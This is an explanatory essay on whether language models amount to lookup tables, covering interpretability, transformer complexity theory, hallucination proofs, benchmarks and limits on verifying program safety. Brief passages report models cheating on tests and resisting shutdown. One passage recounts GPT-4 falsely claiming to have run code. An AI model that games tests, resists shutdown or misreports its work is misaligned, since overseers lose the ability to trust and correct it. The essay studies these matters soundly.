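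The size of GPT-3 also makes pure storage unlikely. A word-for-word copy of its training data would take 7.8 × 10^12 bits, nearly three times what its parameters contain. At the earlier estimate of 2.4 bits per token, a compressed copy would take only 1.2 × 10^12 bits and might fit. But compressing the text that far would require a very good method of predicting English, which a table of stored sentences doesn't include.

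*Against LLM reductionism* argues more generally that calling models "just" lookup tables brings in assumptions that may be false, such as that models only memorise or that they can't handle inputs unlike their training data. It cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms, and that they contain and use representations of the world similar to our own.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* describes how researchers found a pattern of activity inside Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they kept the pattern switched on, Claude's answers turned to the bridge whatever the question was. Later work traced how such patterns combine into circuits, small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, to produce more complex behaviour.

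No single change to a pure lookup table could have this effect. Its entries are independent, so putting the bridge in every answer would require rewriting every row. In Claude, one change affected answers to unrelated questions, so those answers must depend on shared parts.

Inference Magazine takes the circuit research as proof that the model isn't just a giant lookup table. That seems right for the behaviour the researchers traced, but the same model could have memorised its answers to other questions. Showing that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour also takes some care. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out criteria: the circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be located in the circuit and not spread across the network, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts.

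### A table of shallow circuits

If a trained network is partly a table and partly an algorithm, it might be a table of algorithms. One proposal from March 2026 describes language models as huge collections of small circuits, from which the network selects a few for each input. Each circuit performs only a short series of steps, because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers. Circuits can use one another's outputs. Many can also share the same neurons, so a network could hold far more circuits than it has neurons.

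The proposal is meant to explain why capable models aren't the relentless goal-seekers that many alignment researchers once expected. Its author thinks models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to form a complicated new plan. Even when models cheat on tests or try to avoid being shut down, their actions look opportunistic to him rather than part of a larger scheme.

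If this is right, alignment might be fairly simple. The author guesses that ordinary safety training, in which developers reward good outputs and discourage bad ones, has already aligned most of the circuits one by one. He also guesses that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion (10^15) circuits, though he calls this extremely speculative. With enough computing power, safety training might then find and weaken nearly all the bad ones. This is the closest anyone comes to defending premise 3, because it treats a real network as something developers could correct piece by piece, as they could a table.

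Critics replied that it isn't clear what it means for a circuit to be aligned, since a circuit that adds numbers or recalls the capital of France is useful to both an honest accountant and a fraudster. Others pointed out that a system made of simple parts can be very different from those parts. Any computer program can be built from logic gates that each do almost nothing, and human thought presumably comes from fairly crude mechanisms too. One critic expected circuits aligned in this way to behave well only on inputs like those in training.

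Even the toy model has this problem. Suppose its developers want to ban the string 10101. The toy produces it by printing a 0 after 101 and then a 1 after 010. Neither row is harmful by itself, since each also helps produce strings the developers accept. Because the window holds only three digits, the row for 010 can't depend on whether a 1 came before it. To prevent 10101, the developers would have to forbid one of these two outputs everywhere, which would also block many harmless strings.

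A quadrillion circuits form about 5 × 10^29 pairs, so even training that could check every circuit once could not come close to checking every pair. A chain of thought makes this worse, as the author acknowledges, because the model can then use many circuits in succession. He and his critics disagree partly about how much information passes from one step to the next. He thinks a model has to fit its progress into one token at a time, which he treats as a serious obstacle to long plans. His critics answered that later steps can also read the network's internal results from earlier positions, which hold far more than the ten or so bits in a token.

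## What a bounded model can compute

Premise 3 also claims that a lookup table has limited abilities. In recent years, computer scientists have applied the theory of what different kinds of machine can compute to transformers. Some of their theorems show that a single pass through a transformer falls in a rather weak class, and others show that transformers can be as powerful as any computer. These results are compatible because they allow different things to grow with the length of the input.

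### One finite function is always easy

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that a problem needs grows as the input gets longer. A problem with finitely many inputs has a maximum input length, so this growth stops. Chess on a normal board has finitely many positions, so a large enough table could list the best move for each one, and looking up a move would take at most some fixed time. By this standard, chess is as easy as noughts and crosses. Theorists have to generalize chess to boards of every size to make it a hard problem.

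The same is true of tasks for a bounded model. If all the inputs to a task fit in a fixed window, some table gives the right answer to every one, so complexity theory can't show that the task is too hard. (Counting arguments like Ginsberg's do rule out most tables for a model of a given size, but they don't identify which useful tasks are among them.)

Theorems about transformers therefore concern inputs of every length, and Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two ways to handle these inputs. One is to keep a single model, with a fixed window and fixed precision, and add software that decides which tokens it reads at each step. The other is to use a family of models, with longer windows or more precise numbers for longer inputs. Cui and colleagues surveyed 16 papers cited as evidence that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything a computer can,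 and found that 14 were about families. A result about a family shows how much window or precision a task needs at each length, but it doesn't show that any one model can do the task at every length.

### Automata, circuits and Turing machines

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and the current state is the automaton's only memory. Two states are enough to tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s.

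A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which applies a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, to its input bits. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth determines how long the computation takes when gates run in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate all the circuits. Without this rule, each circuit could have answers built into it that are unrelated to those for other lengths, and the family could solve problems that no program can solve.

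A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, and a table of rules gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other machine if its description is on the tape. One universal machine, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries. For example, in state A it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, changing to state B if the symbol is 0 and staying in state A if it is 1.

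### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes the tokens in its window in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) use this to prove a limit on what one pass can compute. They assume that for an input of n tokens, the model stores each number with a precision proportional to log n bits, which is enough to store the position of any token. With 2,048 tokens, a position takes 11 bits, and real models use 16 or 32 bits per number.

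Each layer uses attention to compute weighted averages over the n tokens, then transforms the result at each position separately. A circuit can do both with a depth that doesn't depend on n if it has majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a larger circuit whose depth is still fixed. Its size grows polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n.

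TC⁰ is the class of problems that uniform circuits of this kind can solve, so one pass can only solve problems in TC⁰. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates, and it is strictly weaker because its circuits can't compute a majority vote. More precision doesn't seem to lift the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond practical levels.

Circuits in TC⁰ can count, compare and average long lists of numbers. They probably can't solve systems of linear equations or work out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, TC⁰ circuits could solve systems of linear equations.

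Composing a long list of permutations is a simpler example. Suppose five differently coloured cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and third cups". A person can do this by moving the cups, and a finite automaton can do it with 120 states, one for each possible order. But the problem isn't in AC⁰, and most theorists think it isn't in TC⁰ either.

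The task is difficult because each instruction acts on the result of the previous ones. One shortcut is to combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds, and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so some lists will be too long for this method.

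This may never matter for a fixed window. A list of 2,048 instructions takes 11 rounds, and a model with several dozen layers might have enough layers for all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply only when n is large enough, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on short inputs.

### How much depends on precision

The precision of a real model doesn't grow with its input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of bits of precision can solve only problems in AC⁰ in one pass. One reason is that a number rounded to a few digits can't record an exact average over a very long text.

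*Every Bit Counts* (2026) measures how much precision a transformer with one layer and one attention head needs to tell whether two strings of m bits are equal. For one way of presenting the strings, it needs exactly m/2 bits, rounded up. With 16 bits of precision, it can compare strings of 32 bits but not 33.

The limits are tighter if a single set of parameters has to work at every length and the model has no information about token positions. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) reports an earlier result by Li and Cotterell that such a model recognises exactly the patterns definable in a simple logic of the past, which can express whether something happened earlier but not how many times. So the model can check whether a 0 came somewhere before a 1, but not whether the number of 1s is odd, although a two-state automaton can check that.

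According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), many theorems about what transformers can compute depend on the exact kind of arithmetic assumed. A result that places transformers in a class such as AC⁰ or TC⁰ therefore applies to a particular mathematical description of a transformer, and a slightly different description may fall in another class.

### What chain of thought adds

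With a chain of thought, the model can solve the cup problem by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each step needs only the previous order and the next instruction, so a table with 120 rows for each possible instruction could give the new order. The network still has the same number of layers, but it now runs once for every instruction, and each run can use the results of the one before.

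Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on the composition of permutations and two other tasks that seem to need many sequential steps. The models needed many layers or failed altogether without a chain of thought, but succeeded with one once they had more than a small number of layers. The fourth task was modular addition, which is in TC⁰. In theory, a shallow model can do this without a chain of thought, and one layer was enough for the simplest case.

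The benefit depends on how the chain's length grows with the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out most of the cases below in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), again for models with logarithmic precision.

| Length of the chain for n input tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
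| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, and at most what a Turing machine can do in roughly n² steps with memory proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

A logarithmic chain adds nothing because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel. If the model writes only 0s and 1s, a ten-token chain has 1,024 possible versions, about one for each token in a 1,000-token input. The circuit can include a separate part for each version and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal originally gave a looser limit for this case, which was whatever a Turing machine can do with logarithmic memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter limit described here.

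A linear chain has far too many versions for this trick. With 1,000 binary tokens there are about 10^301.

For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, using one token for each step of the machine. The model has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and which state it entered. To find out what is in the current cell, the model has to:

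1. add up all the moves so far to find the machine's position
2. find the most recent earlier step at which the machine was in that position
3. read what the machine wrote there

For example, suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes a and moves right, writes b and moves right, then writes c and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so it is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote b, so the cell contains b. Attention can both add up the moves and find the last visit to the cell.

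The positive results in the table need assumptions that the limits don't. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised kind of attention that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and they slightly change the standard network design. They also prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. A chain of polynomial length can also be very long. For a 10,000-token input, a chain of n² tokens would have 100 million.

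Li and colleagues reach a similar result with constant precision. They prove that a chain of T tokens lets a transformer compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. A model could do this by writing out the value of each gate in turn. But their version needs a growing embedding size (the number of values that represent each token inside the network), and the parameters can differ for each input length.

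### The window as memory

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the window has to grow with the number of steps, because the model may need to look back at any token in the chain. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, found that the window has to grow only with the amount of memory the computation uses.

Their method treats the window as a queue. Suppose the toy model's table always gives the oldest of the three digits in the window as the next token. Starting from 011, the model writes 0, which moves the window to 110. It then writes 1, giving 101, and another 1, giving 011 again. The digits cycle, so the window never loses them, even though each token drops out after three steps.

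To compute, the model has to change the digits as they cycle through the window. In Li and Wang's construction, the window holds the contents of a Turing machine's tape, and each token also carries the machine's current state. The model reads the oldest token, applies the machine's rule and writes the result at the end of the queue. After one full cycle, it has read every cell.

This gives an exact correspondence. Let s(n) be any amount of memory that is at least n and doesn't shrink as n grows. Then transformers with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, and a window proportional to s(n), can solve exactly the same yes-or-no problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s(n):

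WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The saving can be large, because many problems need much more time than memory. A program searching for a solution to Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, needs modest memory but may take an enormous number of steps. However, going round the queue takes time. A window of a few thousand tokens might be enough to simulate a Turing machine that uses 1,000 cells for a million steps, but the chain of thought could run to a billion tokens or more.

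Li and Wang describe their transformer as constant in size, which is nearly right. Its parameters stay the same as the window grows, except that the positional encoding changes according to a fixed formula. Li and Wang also replace ordinary attention with a version that considers only the tokens with the highest score.

The most important consequence for the lookup-table argument is that N and K limit a model in different ways. A model with few parameters can be universal if its window is long enough, because the program it runs can be part of the prompt. Adding parameters to a model with a short window doesn't give it more working space.

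### What a fixed window means

A deployed model has a fixed window of K tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token, the contents of the window determine the next token, and therefore the next contents of the window. There are V^K possible full windows, so within V^K steps of the first full window, the model either finishes its answer or returns to an earlier window and repeats the same text forever.

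The limit for the toy model is eight steps, and some tables reach it. For example, a table that repeatedly writes 00010111 goes through all eight full windows before it repeats. Many other tables repeat much sooner, like Nardo's model with its window of zeros. If the software samples at random instead, the model can leave a loop and behaves as the Markov chain described earlier.

With GPT-3's vocabulary and window, a model can run for at most about 10^9628 steps before it runs out of new windows. A model that had written a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27, so no model will ever reach this limit.

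Every real computer has a limit of this kind. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible memory states, so in theory it is a finite automaton too. People still call it a general-purpose computer because its memory is large enough for the programs they want to run.

Memory is also the more practical limit for a language model. If GPT-3 has nowhere else to store its work, all of that work must fit in the 4 kilobytes of its window, which is too small for many ordinary computations.

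Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that even with an unlimited window and a chain of thought, a model with finite precision couldn't do arithmetic at every length if the rest of the model stayed fixed. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. But as the input gets longer, rounding makes the model's encoding of positions start to repeat, and some attention weights become so small that they round to zero. Eventually the model can't distinguish one sum from another. Li and Wang avoid this problem by adjusting the encoding of positions whenever they lengthen the window.

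Qiao and colleagues also consider models with unlimited precision. They show that changing one token before the last in an input of n tokens can change the network's final output by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L − 1) / n

where L is the number of layers. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so on a long enough input a single changed digit makes almost no difference to the output, even if it changes the right answer. But "long enough" can be very long. With 96 layers, as in GPT-3, the fraction doesn't fall below 1 until n reaches about 10^264.

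### External memory

The repetition argument assumes that only the window carries over from one step to the next. With external memory, the same window can recur after the files outside it have changed, so the model's later inputs can differ.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used external memory to turn Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B into a universal computer without changing its parameters. The memory is a list of named locations. One location holds the next prompt, another holds the position on a simulated tape, and the rest hold the symbols on the tape. Each state of the simulated Turing machine, U₁₅,₂, has its own prompt, which gives that state's rules in a few lines of simple code.

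Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42, which contains a 0. The software copies the 0 into the prompt for state A and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs instructions to write 0 in the current cell, increase the position by one and use the prompt for state B next. The software carries out these instructions and repeats the process at cell 43 with the prompt for state B.

The model only has to answer about 30 different prompts correctly, and Schuurmans could test them all. The prompts never include the whole tape, or even the number 42. The tape can be as long as the memory allows.

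One objection is that the software, rather than the model, might be doing the essential computation. Schuurmans limited the software to operations that a finite automaton could perform, such as finding a pattern in the text, but he later considered even this a weakness. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes most of the software and gives the model a text longer than its window. At each step, the model reads the beginning of the text, the software adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward by one token.

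With one output token per step, the text can't get longer, so the system's memory is limited to the length of its original input. If the model may sometimes write two tokens, the text can grow and the system becomes universal. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a window of two symbols is enough for universality. Their version of U₁₅,₂ has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each giving the output for one pair of symbols. They wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

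Those 2,027 rules are a lookup table. Schuurmans and colleagues could have replaced Gemini with a program that only looked up the rules, and the system could still have computed anything a computer can. So premise 3 is wrong about capability if the table has access to enough memory. A table on its own can only return one of its entries, but calling it repeatedly and saving the results can produce answers that none of the entries contain.

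How the software handles a long text matters as much as the model does. Cui and colleagues compare the two-symbol system with one that replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills, as coding assistants such as Claude Code can do. If the summary has a fixed maximum length and the model can't go back to the original text, the system is only a finite automaton. It can't always tell whether two long strings are identical, because it has to discard part of the first before it reaches the second.

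Qiao and colleagues extend the universality result to a system closer to a modern agent, with a memory, simple tools, and separate networks for choosing and carrying out actions. They show that for every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that computes the same thing. But their proof is about networks that could be built for the purpose, whereas Schuurmans tested existing models.

The theorems differ mainly in what they allow to grow:

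| Result | What grows with the input | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Window, precision | No chain of thought |
| Polynomial chains give exactly P (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Window, precision | Idealised attention, altered network design |
| T steps can replace T gates (Li and colleagues) | Window, embedding size | Parameters can differ for each length |
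| Window length equals memory space (Li and Wang) | Window | Idealised attention, adjustable encoding of positions |
| A model with external memory is universal (Schuurmans) | External memory | Correct answers to a finite set of prompts |
| A model that adds to a long text is universal (Schuurmans and colleagues) | Text outside the window | Up to two tokens per step, no mistakes in 2,027 rules |
| Agents are universal (Qiao and colleagues) | External memory | Specially constructed networks, simple tools |

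Only the last three results apply to a model whose window and precision both stay fixed, and in each of them the whole system is the universal computer, not the model alone. This makes universality easy to achieve. Cui and colleagues observe that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whichever model it uses. They suggest that theorists instead study what a system can do with a stated amount of time and memory, and whether a model can learn to do it.

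## Arguments from finite inputs to limits on capability

Premise 3 includes the claim that a lookup table has limited abilities. That claim is false for a whole system with enough external memory, but it could still be true of a model that answers questions by itself. Critics of language models have made three main arguments for such limits. Some say that a model can only return what training stored in it, some that it does too little computation per token to solve hard problems, and some that it is mathematically certain to give false answers.

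### Returning what was stored

A lookup table can answer a question only if it already contains the answer. If a model is equivalent to a lookup table, it seems to follow that the model can only repeat what training put into it.

A lookup table equivalent to a language model has an entry for every possible input, but training stores far fewer. GPT-3's training data covered fewer than one in 10^9616 of the entries in its table, so nearly every long text it receives was not in that data.

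Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, describe a program that really does return only what it has stored. Their Rote Memorizer saves every question in its training data along with the answer. It returns the saved answer if a new question matches exactly, and an empty string if not. Suppose questions are at most n tokens long. Let ε be both the error rate we can accept and the risk we can accept of drawing unlucky training data. Then the program needs at most about this many examples:

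(2V^(n+1) / ε) × ln(V^(n+1) / ε)

For the toy model's inputs, with ε at 1%, this number is about 24,000 examples. For questions of up to ten tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary, it is about 10^56, while GPT-3 trained on roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better in the worst case, when the right answers might follow no pattern. So a model that answers new questions well after seeing so little data must be using patterns in the language, as Ginsberg suggested a planning machine would have to use patterns in the world.

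Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that changed from storing answers to calculating them. The network, a transformer with about 200,000 parameters, was trained to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It soon got its training examples right but kept failing on pairs it hadn't seen. Much later in training, its errors on the new pairs suddenly fell almost to zero. By then it was representing each number as a rotation of a circle and adding numbers by combining rotations. A full table would have needed only 12,769 entries, one for each pair, but training still produced a method for calculating the answers.

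That evidence comes from one arithmetic task in a tiny network. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) tested a larger model, a version of Google's PaLM trained on technical text, and it solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They searched the training data for the 100 problems it did best on and found no trace of them. Changing the wording or the numbers didn't lower its accuracy.

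The storage argument holds for facts that follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so it either has the date stored, finds it in the prompt or guesses.

### A fixed amount of work per token

*LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the time of GPT-4, compares two sentences with missing endings. One is missing the last word of "the United States of America", and the other is missing the result of applying SHA1, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code, 500 times to "abc123". A model does the same amount of work for either blank, but the second seems to need far more. The post concludes that no language model could fill it in correctly.

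*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) states this argument as a theorem. A model that represents each token by d numbers needs roughly N² × d operations to process N tokens. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, regardless of the task. A model can't correctly finish a task that needs more operations than it performs. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" (give a plausible but false answer) if its prompt contains a task whose running time grows at least as fast as n³, where n is smaller than N. They extend this conclusion to agents, including those that check other agents' work.

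The argument is sound for a single pass, but it doesn't establish the theorem. The proof relies on a 1965 result that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, which shows that some problems are out of reach but not which ones. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples, multiplying two n × n matrices, seems to be within reach. A prompt that lists both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which grows faster than n³. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the usual method takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million.

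Readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that a larger network does more work per token, so a large enough network could multiply matrices of any given size in one pass. The author accepted this but replied that a network might never learn a function like SHA1. Training improves a network in small steps, but a nearly correct SHA1 calculation gives a completely wrong result, so there is no partial success to build on. This is a better argument, but it is about learning and doesn't depend on the amount of work per token.

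Models can also do more computation by writing more tokens. In the post, GPT-4 was asked to square a 3 × 3 matrix, which takes 27 multiplications. It got every entry wrong when it answered directly, but could do the task when it wrote out the steps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, using a long chain of thought, spelled out the word and counted one D.

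Sikka and Sikka doubt that longer reasoning helps with hard problems, because each step is still the same limited operation and models can't write enough tokens. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* is similarly sceptical of reasoning models. The first reason isn't persuasive, since a computer's processor also works by repeating simple operations, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems show how much repetition can add. The limit on tokens is more serious. Sikka and Sikka cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves for 10 disks and more than a million for 20. People wouldn't want to write out a million moves either, but they could write a program of a few lines to print them.

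A model that can run programs doesn't have to do all the work itself. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one model can, and they mention combining models with more rigorous software. So their paper doesn't justify Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

Many hard problems also get much easier if the answer doesn't have to be perfect. Sikka and Sikka consider how an agent could check that a route is the shortest one through 20 cities. They explicitly exclude shortcuts and approximations, and comparing the route with every other one would take about 6 × 10^16 comparisons. A standard method that records the shortest path through each subset of the cities needs only about 4 × 10^8 steps. If a delivery company just wants a route under 500 kilometres, it can check one by adding up 20 distances.

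GPT-4 once gave a correct answer that seemed to contradict the argument, probably by luck. In a test described in the LessWrong post, it was given 50 numbers between 1 and 100 and asked for four that added up to a target. Trying every combination from a list of n numbers takes a number of steps proportional to n⁴. GPT-4 wrote a program, claimed to have run it and gave four numbers with the right total. Readers then pointed out that it had no way of running programs, and when the code was actually run, it found four different numbers. The list contained up to half the numbers in the range, so after GPT-4 picked three, there was a fair chance that the fourth it needed was there.

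The part of the argument that still holds is mostly about how much computation a model uses. The author estimated that GPT-4 used tens of trillions of operations to write out those 27 multiplications.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no model can avoid false answers, however long it trains and whatever its design. Xu and colleagues assume each question has one correct answer and count any other answer as a hallucination. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

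The method is easiest to see with three models and three yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answers in the last row are the opposites of the answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. Xu and colleagues do the same with infinite lists of models and questions. For any list of models that a program could generate, they define the correct answers so that every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. They can also make every model wrong on infinitely many questions, by choosing a correct answer to the nth question that differs from the answers of the first n models.

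The proof fails if there are only finitely many questions. In the example, a model that answered 1, 0, 0 would make no mistakes. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and the construction guarantees an error in only three of them. The toy model has 14 inputs and 16,384 possible deterministic tables, so a list of 14 models, one per input, leaves out nearly all the tables, including the table of correct answers.

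Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real models have limited resources but treat models as functions that accept text of any length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same assumption in its version of the proof. A model with a bounded window will fail on infinitely many strings if the right answer depends on text that doesn't fit, but the diagonal argument doesn't rule out a perfect model for questions that do fit.

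A perfect table exists for any finite set of questions, as it does for chess on a normal board, as long as each question fits in the window and has a fixed answer. "What time is it?" has no fixed answer. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a question that doesn't fit. A model that reads only the previous two words has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. A longer window removes this limit on what the table can do.

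Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers an unfamiliar question would avoid hallucinating, and that their theorem doesn't cover models that can look up facts in an outside source. (Diagonal arguments also show that some questions about programs are undecidable, which matters for checking alignment.)

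### The errors that remain

That a perfect table exists doesn't mean that training will find it. The practical question is how often a trained model will be wrong.

Even when a model accepts text of any length, it can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still rarely make an error. Suppose that half of all questions are one token long, a quarter are two tokens long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question longer than 20 tokens, and right about the rest, is wrong about infinitely many questions but makes fewer than one error per million questions asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like, whatever the right answers are. Their proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, so the amount of data required can be impractically large. They use the result only to show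 that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice.

Kalai and colleagues find a better reason in facts that follow no pattern. They study base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them helpful or accurate. Let s be the share of the training examples whose question appears only once, E the number of wrong answers to each question, and N now the number of training examples. Let δ measure how far the model is from being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

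s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364, the number of wrong dates. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8%.

This doesn't make hallucinations inevitable either, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they proved an earlier version of the bound. A model can avoid the errors by outputting "I don't know", but it then becomes less well calibrated as a predictor of text. The bound comes from missing information, so it would apply equally to a model with an unlimited window and has little to do with lookup tables.

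### Finite brains

If finite inputs implied serious limits on ability, people would have those limits too. Block argued that some finite table would match everything a person does in a given time, yet people prove theorems and design aircraft.

The other arguments also apply to people. One reader of the LessWrong post remarked that a person with limited time to think can do only a limited amount of computation. Another observed that people get around this by writing down intermediate steps, much as a model does. If a computer could in principle simulate each person's answers, the diagonal construction would give a set of questions on which everyone makes mistakes.

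People keep learning, whereas the parameters of most deployed models stay fixed during use. But a brain that learns is still finite, so an argument that relies only on finiteness applies to people too.

### What test scores can and can't show

Tests show more directly what models can do. Xu and colleagues asked several models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. They gave each model three attempts and counted one correct list as a success. Llama 2 succeeded with strings of up to two letters, Llama 3 with up to three, GPT-3.5 with up to five and GPT-4 with up to six, but all of them failed at seven.

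Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that such tasks are too complex for language models, because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. But the full list for seven letters has only 128 strings and 896 characters, and one of the GPT-4 models had a context window of 128,000 tokens. The prompt also told the models not to answer with a program. The test shows that models from 2023 and 2024 were unreliable at a long, repetitive task. It doesn't show a fixed limit, since the limit ranged from two letters for the weakest models to six for the strongest.

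GPT-4 Turbo correctly listed all 243 five-letter strings made from a, b and c, but failed when the letters were x, y and z. Someone who tested only the first version might have wrongly concluded that the model had mastered the task.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, have the same weakness on a larger scale. A model that gets about 1% of questions wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 randomly chosen questions correctly. If it gets one question in a million wrong, it will almost certainly get a perfect score. Even a very low average error rate gives little protection against someone searching for a question the model gets wrong.

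The scoring can hide errors too. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by guessing.

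## Checking alignment by trying every input

According to Premise 3, a lookup table can also be inspected entry by entry. An inspector who read every entry and knew which outputs were bad would find them all, including those a benchmark misses. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can check what programs do, but only for programs with unlimited memory. A bounded model can be checked completely, though this usually takes far too long.

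### Why no method can check every program

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. Watching it for a million steps shows only that it hasn't opened the safe yet.

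A program can run any calculation instead of this search and open the safe when the calculation ends. A gatekeeper that was right about all such programs could therefore tell whether any given calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible. If a program D could do this, someone could write a program P that runs D on P's own code, then stops if D predicts that P will run forever and runs forever if D predicts that P will stop. D would therefore be wrong about P.

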